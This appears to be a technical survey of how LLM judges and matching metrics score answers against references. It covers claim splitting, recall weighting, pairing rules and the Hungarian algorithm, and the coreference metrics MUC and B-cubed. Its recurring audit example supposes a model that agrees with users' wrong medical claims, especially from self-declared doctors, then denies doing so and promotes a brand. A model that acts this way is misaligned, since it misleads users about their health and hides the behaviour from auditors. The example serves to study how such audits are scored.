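The ASQA scores for splitting the answer overstate how well the judges did, because half the rows are exact copies of the reference and a judge that called everything supported would score 0.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite scored only slightly higher because they recognised 16% and 12.5% of the partial answers as partial. Splitting the reference instead raised those shares to 87% and 74.5%, and raised Opus-4.6's from 55.5% to 95%.

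One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in October 1928. The partial answer gives only the first date. When Opus-4.6 split the answer into claims, it rated the answer supported, since its single claim is correct. Under the holistic and reference-splitting designs, it rated the same answer partially supported.

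Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than the holistic design on ASQA. On QAMPARI it used 63–69% more for almost no gain, because the holistic design was already right more than 99% of the time. It seems easy to detect that half of a plain list is missing, even without splitting the answer or the reference.

Splitting both texts cost the most and, on ASQA, was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. This may be because the judge had to combine two checks into one label and was more likely to choose "supported" after finding that every claim in the answer was correct. An evaluation that reports precision and recall separately can avoid this by running each check on its own.

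On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer beat the holistic design with all four judges and used 8 to 28 fewer tokens. For Opus-4.6 and GPT-4.1, the lead is too small to mean much, since the two designs differed on only four questions. For Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet-4.6, splitting the answer did better on 12 questions and worse on none. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference, so the judge doesn't need to look for omissions. For example, one wrong answer tells the reader to drive on the right, while the reference says the correct side depends on the country. Opus-4.6 rated this answer partially supported under the holistic design and unsupported when it split either the answer or the reference.

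The holistic prompt mentioned completeness, but the main answer-splitting prompt didn't. To check whether this explained the gap, Zhang tried an answer-splitting prompt that also asked for completeness. On 50 ASQA rows, Opus-4.6 stayed at 0.78 with this prompt, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 with three versions of the holistic prompt.

The output format may explain more. When Opus-4.6 was given holistic instructions but had to fill in the answer-splitting design's fields, its accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.80. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.62, close to the 0.58 it scored when splitting the answer. Each drop is only four or five rows, but they suggest that a judge is more likely to overlook omissions when the form has no separate field for them.

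All four designs also asked for the label first and the lists of claims afterwards, so a judge that wrote only what the prompt requested chose its label before listing any claims. A pipeline that checks the claims first and computes the score from the results might behave differently.

### How close the check is to the label

Zhang created ASQA's partial answers by leaving out half of the benchmark's short answers. A judge that splits the reference and looks for missing claims does nearly the same check that defined the label. As Zhang acknowledges, the score of 0.975 is strong evidence that this judge enforces strict completeness, but not that it judges factual correctness better.

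Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, judging whether each answer was factually correct given the question and the reference. These labels matched the constructed ones on every TruthfulQA and QAMPARI row. But Zhang considered nine of the ten partial answers from ASQA fully supported. One of the nine correctly dates the ratification of the 13th Amendment to 6 December 1865 but leaves out the date Congress passed it, which the question didn't ask for.

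The table shows how many of the 60 rows each design got right under the two sets of labels.

| Judge | Labels | Answer split | Holistic | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

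With the hand labels, splitting the answer overtakes the holistic design for every judge, and splitting the reference comes last. The lead over the holistic design is only one or two rows, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, changing nine labels reversed the order.

The strict standard is right for recall in an audit, because each claim on the reference list describes something the evaluator wanted the auditor to find. Someone who asks about ratification, by contrast, can do without the date of the vote in Congress. If the evaluator instead takes the reference claims from a longer text, such as a model answer, many may be incidental, and the judge will penalise good answers for omitting them.

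This may have happened in Zhang's last test, in which Opus-4.6 and Sonnet-4.6 wrote their own answers to 50 ASQA questions. The judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers as complete. Those rejections could have been correct, because nobody had checked that the full answers covered the whole reference. The shortened versions were no more reliable, because a quarter of them differed from the full answer only by an extra full stop.

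Fox and colleagues' result may also be circular, because they built their benchmark by listing the facts in each transcript, much as their pipeline does. They respond that a second fact-listing method, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, did equally well. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without telling the physician which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This is a small sample and the physician was one of the paper's authors, but it is better evidence than agreement with constructed labels.

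### Measures of recall

Evaluators who split the reference must decide when a claim is covered and how much each claim should count. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) counts a reference claim as covered if one answer claim implies it or several do so together. In the audit example, a strict judge found no single answer claim that contained all of the merged claim r1–r3. Together, p1 and p3 do contain it, so this rule would raise recall from 0 to 1/2.

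Checking every combination of answer claims would take too long, since 20 claims have more than a million combinations. Ardestani and colleagues therefore draw up a shortlist for each reference claim, first by shared words and then, if necessary, by similarity of meaning. A language model decides whether anything on the shortlist implies the reference claim. It rarely took more than three answer claims to imply a reference claim.

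They compared this with a single prompt that contained all the claims from both texts, using Gemini 1.5 Flash for both methods. The F1 for identifying correct matches rose from 0.52 with the single prompt to 0.86 on QAMPARI, and from 0.36 to 0.80 on RoMQA, another set of questions with many answers. On ExpertQA, where the answers are paragraphs on specialist subjects, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.53. The labels came from another language model, which had agreed well with human annotators on a small sample. With the single prompt, the model often matched a reference claim to itself instead of to a claim in the answer.

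*LongRecall* gives every reference claim the same weight, even though its claims may be compound, and it requires the same granularity on both sides. *Beyond Precision* instead weights claims by importance. It retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (*r*) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (*s*). With equal weight on the two ratings:

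importance = (*r* − 1)/4 + (*s* − 1)/4

weighted recall = importance of the covered facts / importance of all the facts

In the audit example, suppose r1 and r4, the two kinds of misconduct, get 5 on both scales, and r2 and r3, the trigger and the denial, get 3. Then r1 and r4 each have an importance of 2, and r2 and r3 each have an importance of 1. The report covers all but r4, so its weighted recall is 4/6, or 0.67, compared with 0.75 without weights. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has no effect on the score.

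*Beyond Precision* tested six models on three kinds of writing task. Unweighted recall was between 3% and 11% for biographies and between 4% and 9% for LongForm, a varied set of writing prompts, and every model had higher precision than recall on both. On LongFact, the third set, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, so the paper's general conclusion that models do better on precision doesn't hold there. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the highest recall on LongFact, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. It made about eight claims for every reference fact. Models covered the few facts ranked most important more reliably than the full set.

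In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that a flat list of facts is often the wrong kind of reference. For example, a good answer to "Which dishes use this ingredient?" names several dishes, but no particular dish is essential. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them from smart glasses. Each reference consists of items of five types: single facts, lists that need every entry, flexible lists that need only some, ordered processes, and relationships. Each item is also labelled answer-critical, valuable or context.

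Fixed rules turn the items into separate checks, about 15 per question. A flexible list of seven critical dishes becomes one critical check for naming at least two of them and one valuable check for each dish. A process becomes a check for each step and another for their order. In an audit, a flexible list could be used to require two examples of a wrong dosage rather than every one the model might give.

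The judge marks each check as met, partially met, missing or contradicted. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of each, the score for one level of importance is

(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

An answer that meets eight checks out of ten scores 0.8 if it omits the other two, but 0.33 if it contradicts them. The total weights the critical level at 60%, the valuable level at 30% and context at 10%.

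The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Two other judges produced nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini, because all three judges used references that Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted and human annotators revised.

Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions need more than single facts, and conclude that a flat list would be wrong for them. This is slightly overstated, because when an answer must include every entry on a list, each entry can be its own check. The share of questions with a flexible list, 86%, is a better guide to how many questions a flat list would be wrong for.

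Neither way of weighting fully removes the effect of granularity. Suppose r1 and r4 are critical, r2 and r3 are valuable, and the unused context weight is divided proportionally between the other two levels. The audit report's GAMUT score is then 0.67. Splitting r3 into ten claims, all of which the report covers, leaves this score unchanged because the valuable level keeps its fixed share. Plain recall rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and importance-weighted recall rises from 0.67 to 0.87 if each new claim keeps r3's ratings. But splitting r1 into three raises the GAMUT score to 0.83, because r1 now outweighs r4 within the critical level. Fixed level weights therefore protect against uneven splitting between levels, but not within a level.

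Like any method that splits only the reference, GAMUT also misses false claims about things the reference doesn't cover. The false accusation in p4 doesn't lower the auditor's score, because it doesn't contradict any of the checks. To address this, *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that serve groups, has the judge also count the additional factual points in an answer. Precision is the number of reference facts recovered divided by the sum of that number and the number of additional points. For the audit report this gives 3/4 if p4 is the only additional point, but 3/5 if the judge also counts the wrong dosage in p2. The judge therefore has to decide what counts as a claim even though it doesn't split the answer into a list of claims.

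## Rules for pairing answer claims with reference claims

Once the judge has filled in the match matrix, the evaluator must decide which of the accepted pairs count. In the audit example, two answer claims share r1, and p3 covers both r2 and r3. The report's F1 is 0.50, 0.60 or 0.75, depending on how much sharing the pairing rule allows.

### The four rules

Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction*, describe a framework that contains all four rules. They wrote it for programs that turn text into structured records, such as events or relations, but it works for any two sets of items. The predicted items form one side of a bipartite graph and the reference items form the other, so every link joins a predicted item to a reference item. Each link has a similarity between 0 and 1. A pairing *M* is a selection of links, and the score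 is the highest total similarity that any permitted pairing can reach:

total = max over permitted *M* of Σ *s*(*i*, *j*), summed over the pairs (*i*, *j*) in *M*

For claims, *s*(*i*, *j*) is the entry in the match matrix for answer claim *i* and reference claim *j*. With a yes-or-no judge, it is 1 for an accepted pair and 0 otherwise. The rules differ only in which pairings they permit:

- One-to-one pairing: each answer claim and each reference claim may have at most one partner.
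- Many-to-one pairing: each answer claim may have at most one partner, but several answer claims may share a reference claim.
- One-to-many pairing: each reference claim may have at most one partner, but one answer claim may cover several reference claims.
- Unrestricted pairing: every accepted pair counts.

Chen and colleagues show that many established metrics are special cases. For example, the coreference resolution metric CEAF pairs entities one-to-one.

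The table applies each rule to the audit example, which has four answer claims and four reference claims.

| Pairing rule | Pairs kept | Matched answer claims | Covered reference claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | p1–r1, p2–r1, p3–r2, p3–r3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Many-to-one | p1–r1, p2–r1, p3–r2 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One-to-many | p1–r1, p3–r2, p3–r3 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
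| One-to-one | p1–r1, p3–r2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Some of these choices are arbitrary. One-to-one pairing could match r1 with p2 instead of p1, and p3 with r3 instead of r2, without changing the counts.

Many-to-one pairing lets several answer claims share a reference claim but allows each answer claim only one partner. Its precision equals that of unrestricted pairing, because every answer claim with at least one accepted pair can keep a partner. Its recall equals that of one-to-one pairing, because each covered reference claim needs its own answer claim. One-to-many pairing has the precision of one-to-one pairing and the recall of unrestricted pairing. These results hold for any yes-or-no match matrix, as long as the evaluator breaks ties in favour of covering more claims.

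The condition about ties matters because ties can change recall. Suppose two answer claims each match both r1 and r2. Under many-to-one pairing, both could be paired with r1, which covers one reference claim, or each could be paired with a different one, which covers two. The total similarity is 2 either way, so the formula doesn't determine which pairing to use. A program that keeps the first match it finds could therefore report a different recall after someone reorders the reference list.

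### Counting claims and counting pairs

The table counts claims that have a partner, while the formula adds up accepted pairs. These counts are equal only under one-to-one pairing.

With unrestricted pairing, the audit example has four accepted pairs and four answer claims, so counting pairs gives a precision of 4/4 = 1.0 even though p4 is false. Recall is also 4/4 = 1.0, even though the auditor never noticed the brand promotion. p3 counts twice, which makes up for p4, and r1 counts twice, which makes up for r4. If the judge also accepted p3–r1, which would be reasonable because p3 refers back to the same behaviour, precision would exceed 1, at 5/4.

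Each one-sided rule inflates either precision or recall. Many-to-one pairing keeps three pairs. Dividing this count by the four answer claims gives the correct precision, 0.75, but dividing it by the four reference claims gives a recall of 0.75 instead of 0.50. One-to-many pairing inflates precision in the same way.

For precision, Chen and colleagues divide by the total that the predicted set gets when matched with itself, and for recall they do the same with the reference set. Under one-to-one pairing, this total equals the number of items, because each item pairs with itself at a similarity of 1. Under unrestricted pairing it can be larger, but that doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the judge accepts p1 and p2 as matches for each other. Matching the report with itself then gives six pairs, because each of the four claims pairs with itself and p1 and p2 also pair with each other in both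 directions. Precision falls to 4/6, or 0.67. But if each reference claim matches only itself, recall is still 4/4, even though r4 is missing. Counting the claims that have at least one partner avoids the problem under every pairing rule.

### Why one-to-one scores are never higher

For a fixed match matrix, precision and recall under one-to-one pairing can't exceed their values under unrestricted pairing. The proof is short. One-to-one pairing keeps some of the accepted pairs and drops the rest. Any claim with a partner among the kept pairs also has that partner among all the accepted pairs. So if *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the numbers of matched answer claims and covered reference claims under one-to-one pairing, and *a* and *b* are the numbers under unrestricted pairing,

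*a*₁ ≤ *a* and *b*₁ ≤ *b*

Both rules use the same numbers of claims, *n* and *m*, so *a*₁/*n* ≤ *a*/*n* and *b*₁/*m* ≤ *b*/*m*. F1 can't be higher either, because it never falls when precision or recall rises. The same argument works for the two one-sided rules. The scores are equal when no claim needs to share a partner, for example when every claim has at most one accepted pair.

This holds only if the match matrix is the same. If one evaluation has a judge compare every pair and another has a judge choose the pairs itself, the judges may accept different pairs, and the one-to-one score could be higher.

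### Optimal and greedy assignment

The other three rules let claims on at least one side share a partner, so a program can choose partners claim by claim. One-to-one pairing is harder because giving one claim a partner makes that partner unavailable to the others.

In the audit example, the answer is easy to check by hand, but larger matrices need a systematic method. Every accepted pair contains either r1 or p3, and each can appear only once, so a one-to-one pairing can have at most two pairs.

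The simplest is greedy pairing. It takes the most similar pair, removes both claims, takes the most similar pair among those that remain, and so on. Suppose there are two answer claims, a and b, and two reference claims, 1 and 2, with these similarities:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.8 | 0 |

Greedy pairing picks a–1 first because its similarity, 0.9, is the highest. That leaves only b–2, which has a similarity of 0, so the total is 0.9 with one usable pair. Pairing a with 2 and b with 1 instead gives a total of 1.6 and two usable pairs. If both of those pairs are correct, greedy pairing halves precision and recall only because it paired claim 1 with the wrong answer claim.

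An optimal assignment is the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. For two claims on each side, a program can compare the only two complete pairings, but for ten on each side there are more than 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm, which Chen and colleagues recommend, finds the best one without listing them all. On the example it works as follows:

1. Subtract each similarity from 1 to get a cost. Row a becomes 0.1 and 0.2, and row b becomes 0.2 and 1.
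2. Subtract the lowest cost in each row from that whole row. Row a becomes 0 and 0.1, and row b becomes 0 and 0.8.
3. Do the same for each column. The first column already contains a 0. The lowest cost in the second is 0.1, so row a becomes 0 and 0, and row b becomes 0 and 0.7.
4. Look for a complete set of zeros with no two in the same row or column. Here these are a–2 and b–1, which form the optimal assignment.

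This works because every complete pairing uses exactly one cell from each row and each column. Subtracting a constant from a row or column therefore lowers the cost of every complete pairing by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Since no remaining cost is negative, a complete pairing made only of zeros has the lowest total cost. If step 4 finds too few zeros, the algorithm adjusts the costs further until there are enough. If the lists differ in length, the program adds dummy claims with a similarity of 0 to the shorter one.

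Greedy pairing always reaches at least half of the optimal total similarity. Each pair it selects can block at most two pairs of the optimal assignment, and neither can have a higher similarity than the pair that blocked it. But there is little reason to accept any loss, because standard software solves the assignment problem exactly and, for lists of this size, takes far less time than one call to a judge.

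### Highest total or most pairs

The optimal assignment doesn't always contain the most accepted pairs. Say the similarities in the example were 0.9 for a–1, 0.4 for a–2 and b–1, and 0 for b–2, and the evaluator accepted anything above 0.3. The optimal assignment would pair a with 1, for a total of 0.9 but only one accepted pair. Pairing a with 2 and b with 1 would give two accepted pairs, but a total of only 0.8.

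A higher cutoff makes it less likely that a smaller set of pairs will have a higher total score than a larger set, but doesn't rule it out. With a cutoff of 0.5, one pair can't have a higher total than two accepted pairs, but two pairs at 1.0 have a higher total than three at 0.6. Even at a cutoff of 0.9, ten pairs at 1.0 have a higher total than eleven at 0.9.

Applying the cutoff after the assignment causes a related problem, because pairs that the evaluator later rejects can still affect the result. Suppose the similarities are 0.6 for a–1, 1.0 for a–2, 0.3 for b–1 and 0.55 for b–2, with a cutoff of 0.5. The highest total, 1.3, comes from a–2 and b–1, but b–1 then fails the cutoff. The other pairing totals 1.15, and both of its pairs pass.

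Both problems disappear if the evaluator converts every similarity to 1 (match) or 0 (no match) before running the assignment. The total similarity is then the number of accepted pairs. One-to-one F1 is twice that number divided by *n* + *m*, so the pairing with the most accepted pairs also has the highest F1. If pairs earn partial credit, the evaluator has to choose what to maximise. For example, *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) uses the one-to-one pairing with the highest F1.

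### Pairing first and judging afterwards

*ListQA* reduces calls to the judge by first pairing list items according to word overlap, then judging only those pairs. It measures overlap with ROUGE-1, here the F1 score for shared words, and uses a solver to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total overlap. Unpaired items count as incorrect.

Matching by word overlap works well for that benchmark. In the paper's manual check, 3,303 of 3,313 alignments were correct. Most of the items were wrong answers, which have no correct match, so the check is less informative about correct items than its size suggests. But a second test also supports this method. Replacing word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning left the score unchanged for 91% of one model's answers and 94% of another's, and changed the overall F1 by less than 0.002. The final scores also correlated at 0.965 with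 scores based on human grading.

*ListQA* points out that the items in these lists are mostly names, dates and titles, which leave little room for paraphrase. Audit claims are sentences, and two unrelated sentences can share many common words. Suppose the auditor in the example had left out p1 and reported only p2, p3 and p4. Claim p2, "it agrees when a user gives a wrong dosage", should be paired with r1, "the model agrees with users' wrong medical claims". They share only "agrees" and "wrong", so their ROUGE-1 score is 0.24. But p2 scores 0.40 with r2, "it does so when the user claims to be a doctor", because they share "it", "when", "a" and "user".

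The solver therefore assigns p2 to r2, p3 to r3 and p4 to r4. The judge accepts only p3–r3, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.29. If the judge had seen all the pairs first, one-to-one pairing would have kept p2–r1 and one of p3's matches, for an F1 of 0.57. The mistake doesn't lower the original report's score, but only because that report includes p1, which is paired with r1.

For audit reports, judging all the claim pairs before assigning matches is safer. If that takes too many calls, the judge can read one answer claim alongside the whole reference list and name every reference claim that matches. This still fills in the whole matrix but needs only one call per answer claim, as many as *ListQA* makes when the two lists are of equal length.

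Some lists also have an order, such as the steps of a plan. About 15% of the questions in *ListQA* ask for a particular sequence, and for these it also reports a stricter score that pairs items by position. In its example, a model names the first four winners of an award but swaps the first two, and F1 drops from 1.0 to 0.5. Pairing by position penalizes omissions heavily. A model that left out the first winner and listed the other three in order would score 0, because every item would be one place too early. Chen and colleagues define a more lenient score, which takes the highest total among pairings that keep both lists in order. It would give the swapped list 0.75 and the list with the omission 0.86.

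### Letting the judge do the pairing

The judge can also pair the claims itself. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models to diagnose patients from the records available when a hospital admitted them from its emergency department. A language model judge reads the model's diagnoses and the reference diagnoses, pairs them one-to-one and returns the number of matched pairs. Matching by words wouldn't work because a model can write "CAD" where the reference has "coronary artery disease".

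To test the method, Li and colleagues had a second judge model score all 6,975 predictions again. It found the same number of pairs as the first judge in 89.7% of cases and came within one pair in 99.9%. In a manual review of 100 predictions, the count matched the first judge's in 94 cases and differed by one in the other six.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the lists are short. The emergency visits average about 1.6 recorded diagnoses. When a visit has only one, the count of matched pairs can only be 0 or 1, so two judges can't differ by more than one pair. One pair also changes the score of such a short list a lot. Across individual cases, the two judges' F1 scores correlated at 0.81, which is noticeably weaker than the agreement on counts suggests.

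Judges can also agree on the number of pairs without choosing the same pairs. One might match the first diagnosis and miss the second, while the other does the opposite. Because the judge returns only a number, nobody can check whether it followed the one-to-one rule or recompute the score under a different rule. If the judge also listed the pairs it chose, readers could check whether it followed the rule. To recompute the score, they would need all the accepted pairs, including those that the one-to-one rule leaves out.

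### Whether system rankings change

The best evidence on how much matching methods affect rankings comes from machine translation. An automatic evaluator marks the spans of a translation that contain errors, and researchers compare them with the spans that human experts marked. As with claims, one of the evaluator's spans can overlap several expert spans, and vice versa, so researchers need a rule for pairing them.

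Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 evaluators under several measures. Three use one-to-one pairing. The strictest accepts a pair only if the spans have identical boundaries, the loosest accepts any overlap, and the third gives credit in proportion to the overlap. A fourth measure, from the WMT 2025 machine translation conference, adds up the overlapping characters without pairing spans. With counts pooled over all translations, AIP.sec came 1st with exact boundaries, 7th with any overlap, 6th with proportional credit and 12th on the conference measure. XCOMET-XXL came 11th, 3rd, 5th and 4th on the same four measures.

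One-to-one pairing didn't prevent manipulation of the loosest measure. When Perrella and colleagues artificially lengthened the spans that four language models had marked, F1 rose under the any-overlap measure and fell under the other two. Longer spans locate an error less precisely but are more likely to overlap an expert's span. Vague claims could have the same advantage with a lenient judge, and a pairing rule wouldn't remove it, because the rule only limits how often each claim can count.

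Averaging had an even larger effect. One evaluator ranked last of the 13 under all three one-to-one measures when Perrella and colleagues pooled the counts, but first under all three when they averaged F1 over translations. It found only about 6% of the errors, but many translations had no errors, and an evaluator that correctly marks nothing in one of those gets an F1 of 1. Perrella and colleagues therefore recommend pooling. In an audit, scoring the control models separately would remove the advantage of marking nothing without giving more weight to models with long reference lists.

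In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) gave several language models the same instructions for finding errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then scored the same outputs in three ways. Their main method accepts any overlap between annotations and looks for the largest number of one-to-one pairs. The second is Perrella and colleagues' method with proportional credit. In the third, GPT-5.4 reads both sets of annotations and matches those that describe the same error, even if their boundaries differ. The table shows the F1 scores of three models and of a human expert, each scored against other experts.

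| Evaluator | Most pairs, any overlap | Credit by overlap | Matching by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 34.8 | 51.7 to 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 39.6 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 54.1 |
| Human expert | 45.5 | 40.2 | 53.1 |

(The values 34.8 and 40.2 follow from the drops in precision and recall that Popov and colleagues report. For GPT-5.4 in the last column, they give only the range for the three models.)

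The rankings differ between the three methods. GPT-5.4 is the best of the three models in the first column and the worst in the second, while Claude has the highest score in the third. The human expert is behind all three models in the first column and ahead of them in the second. With proportional credit, precision fell by 14 to 20 points for the models and 6 for the human, because the models' spans often extended beyond the experts'. Popov and colleagues conclude that their evaluators are strong under all three methods, but that their order depends on the definition of a match. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may be biased in the third method, since it is one of the models being evaluated.

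Neither study isolates the pairing rule by holding the match matrix fixed and changing only how many partners a claim can have. The methods also differ in which pairs they accept and how much credit they give, and the conference measure that drops pairing gives long errors more weight.

The choice of pairing rule alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second auditor submits three claims about the model in the audit example: one matches only r1, one matches only r4, and one is false. No claim has more than one match, so this report has an F1 of 0.57 under every rule. The original report scores higher under unrestricted pairing (0.75) and either one-sided rule (0.60), but lower under one-to-one pairing (0.50).

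### When each rule is the right one

One-to-one pairing is right when the answer and the reference both list separate items at the same granularity. Chen and colleagues note that most metrics use it because systems usually try to produce one item for each item in the reference. Lists of award winners or diagnoses fit this description fairly well. A repeated winner adds no information, and under this rule it lowers precision.

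One-to-one pairing penalises an answer for dividing its claims differently from the reference. The auditor's p3 includes both the trigger and the denial, but can earn credit for only one. Splitting it into two claims would raise the one-to-one F1 from 0.50 to 0.67 without adding any information. Under unrestricted pairing, the same split would barely change F1.

Many-to-one pairing suits a reference list that is coarser than the answer. Chen and colleagues recommend one-sided limits when each reference item is a set and the system predicts members of those sets. For example, three answer claims each describe part of the merged claim r1–r3, but one-to-one pairing counts two of them as errors. With many-to-one pairing, however, several answer claims can repeat the same point and all count as correct.

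One-to-many pairing suits the opposite case, where an answer claim combines several points that the reference list separates. The auditor gets full credit for p3 but only one credit for p1 and p2 together. This roughly matches the common-sense view that p2 adds little to the report, but p2 then lowers precision as much as the false accusation in p4 does. The rule is only safe if the evaluator has split the answer or checked it for errors. Otherwise, false statements in a long claim can go unnoticed, as they did in the unsplit report.

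Unrestricted pairing is right when some answer claims are finer than the reference claims and others are coarser, and the evaluator wants to measure separately whether the reference list supports each answer claim and whether the answer covers each reference claim. Of the four rules, it is the least sensitive to how the auditor divided the report into claims, but it needs a separate safeguard against repetition. An evaluator unsure which rule fits can compute all four scores from the same match matrix without calling the judge again.

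## Coreference metrics and how each was shown to fail

Computational linguists who work on coreference resolution have argued since the 1990s about how to compare a program's output with a reference when the two are grouped differently. Coreference resolution is the task of grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. In "Anna told Tom that she had lost his keys", a correct program puts "Anna" and "she" in one group and "Tom" and "his" in another. Each referring expression is called a mention, and each group is called an entity. "His keys" is a singleton, an entity with only one mention.

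Researchers score a program by comparing its grouping with one made by human annotators. A program may split one reference entity into three, merge two into one, or do both. The scorer therefore has to decide which output entities earn credit for which reference entities, and how many times each can earn it. This is the same problem as choosing a pairing rule for claims.

In the formulas below, *K* is a reference entity, *R* is an output entity, |*K*| is the number of mentions in *K*, and |*K* ∩ *R*| is the number that *K* and *R* share. The formulas give recall, and swapping *K* and *R* gives precision.

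### MUC

In *A Model-Theoretic Coreference Scoring Scheme*, Vilain, Burger and colleagues proposed the MUC metric, named after the Message Understanding Conference, for the sixth conference in 1995. It is the oldest coreference metric still in use. An earlier scheme relied on the individual links between mentions and gave unintuitive results even in simple cases. MUC instead uses the smallest number of links needed to connect all of an entity's mentions. An entity with five mentions needs four links, and if a program splits it into two groups, one link is missing.

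MUC recall = Σ (|*K*| − parts(*K*)) / Σ (|*K*| − 1)

Here parts(*K*) is the number of groups the output divides *K* into. Each mention the program missed counts as its own group.

Luo (2005), in *On Coreference Resolution Performance Metrics*, used a small artificial example to show what is wrong with this. It has twelve mentions, which he labels 1 to 9 and A to C, in three reference entities: {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8, 9, A, B, C}. Four programs return these groupings:

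- (a) {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8, 9, A, B, C}, which merges the small entity with a large one
- (b) {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, A, B, C} and {6, 7}, which merges the two large entities
- (c) all twelve mentions in one entity
- (d) twelve singletons

Luo considers (a) the best and (d) the worst, with (b) better than (c). The table gives his F1 scores for each output under MUC, B-cubed and the two versions of his own metric, CEAF:

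| Metric | Output (a) | Output (b) | Output (c) | Output (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.900 | – |
| B-cubed | 0.865 | 0.737 | 0.545 | 0.400 |
| Mention-based CEAF | 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.250 |
| Entity-based CEAF | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.294 | 0.178 |

Output (c) puts all the mentions in one entity, so it contains no information about which ones belong together, yet its MUC score is 0.90. The reference entities need 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 links, and (c) preserves all of them, so recall is 9/9. The single output entity needs 11 links, and only two are wrong because two links are enough to join three entities. Precision is therefore 9/11. Outputs (a) and (b) each have one wrong link out of ten, so they get the same MUC score. Output (d) has no MUC score because singletons contain no links.

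If a text has *N* mentions in *E* entities, putting them all in one entity gives a MUC recall of 1 and a precision of (*N* − *E*) / (*N* − 1). The more mentions each entity has, the closer this precision gets to 1. In *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, Moosavi and Strube (2016) tested this strategy on the English test set from the CoNLL 2012 competition, a standard benchmark. Linking all the reference mentions together gave a MUC F1 of 87.91, while one of the best programs of the time scored 72.60. The comparison is a little unfair, since the program had to find the mentions itself. When they linked all the mentions found by a program, the MUC F1 fell to 44.28.

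Long texts make the fault worse. *How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (Duron-Tejedor, Amsili and Poibeau, 2024) counts 11,888 mentions of characters in the French novel *Manon Lescaut*, in 143 groups and 56 singletons. By the formula above, a program that treated every character as the same person would have a MUC precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.99.

### B-cubed

B-cubed followed in 1998. It covers singletons, and it also addresses MUC's indifference to the size of an error: merging two singletons costs one link under MUC, and so does merging the two most prominent entities in the text. B-cubed scores each mention separately. A mention's recall is the share of its reference entity that the program has put in the same group, including the mention itself. Its precision is the share of its output group that belongs with it. Averaging over mentions gives

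B-cubed recall = Σ (|*K* ∩ *R*|² / |*K*|) / Σ |*K*|

where the upper sum covers every combination of *K* and *R*. The square is there because each of the |*K* ∩ *R*| shared mentions has a recall of |*K* ∩ *R*| / |*K*|.

This gives Luo's first two outputs different scores. Output (b) puts ten mentions in one group, where each belongs with only half of the members, so precision is (10 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.58. Output (a) merges a smaller entity, so its precision is higher, at 0.76.

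But output (c) still has perfect recall, because every mention is in the same group as the rest of its reference entity. Luo calls this counterintuitive, since none of the three reference entities appears in the output. He says it happens because B-cubed uses the one output entity three times, once for each reference entity. Precision has the opposite problem. In output (d), every mention is alone, so no group contains a wrong mention and precision is 1.

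Moosavi and Strube point out that the perfect recall is defensible, because all the mentions that should be together are together. On this view, precision should penalise the merger, and it does, falling to 0.375. The resulting F1 for (c) is 0.545, which is still high for an output that makes no distinctions between mentions.

B-cubed also rewards repetition, because if a program puts the same mention in several output entities, every copy earns credit. Moosavi and Strube note that a program can repeat a mention by accident, for example by extracting the same pronoun twice from a sentence's parse tree.

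Coreference programs usually miss some mentions and invent others, and researchers have disagreed about how B-cubed should score these errors. In *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions*, Pradhan, Luo and colleagues (2014) criticise variants that add or delete mentions before scoring. Suppose the reference entity is {a, b, c} and the program returns {a, b, d}. One variant gives a precision of 1.00, although d is wrong. Another gives 0.556, which rises to 0.667 if the program makes a second mistake by also returning c as a singleton.

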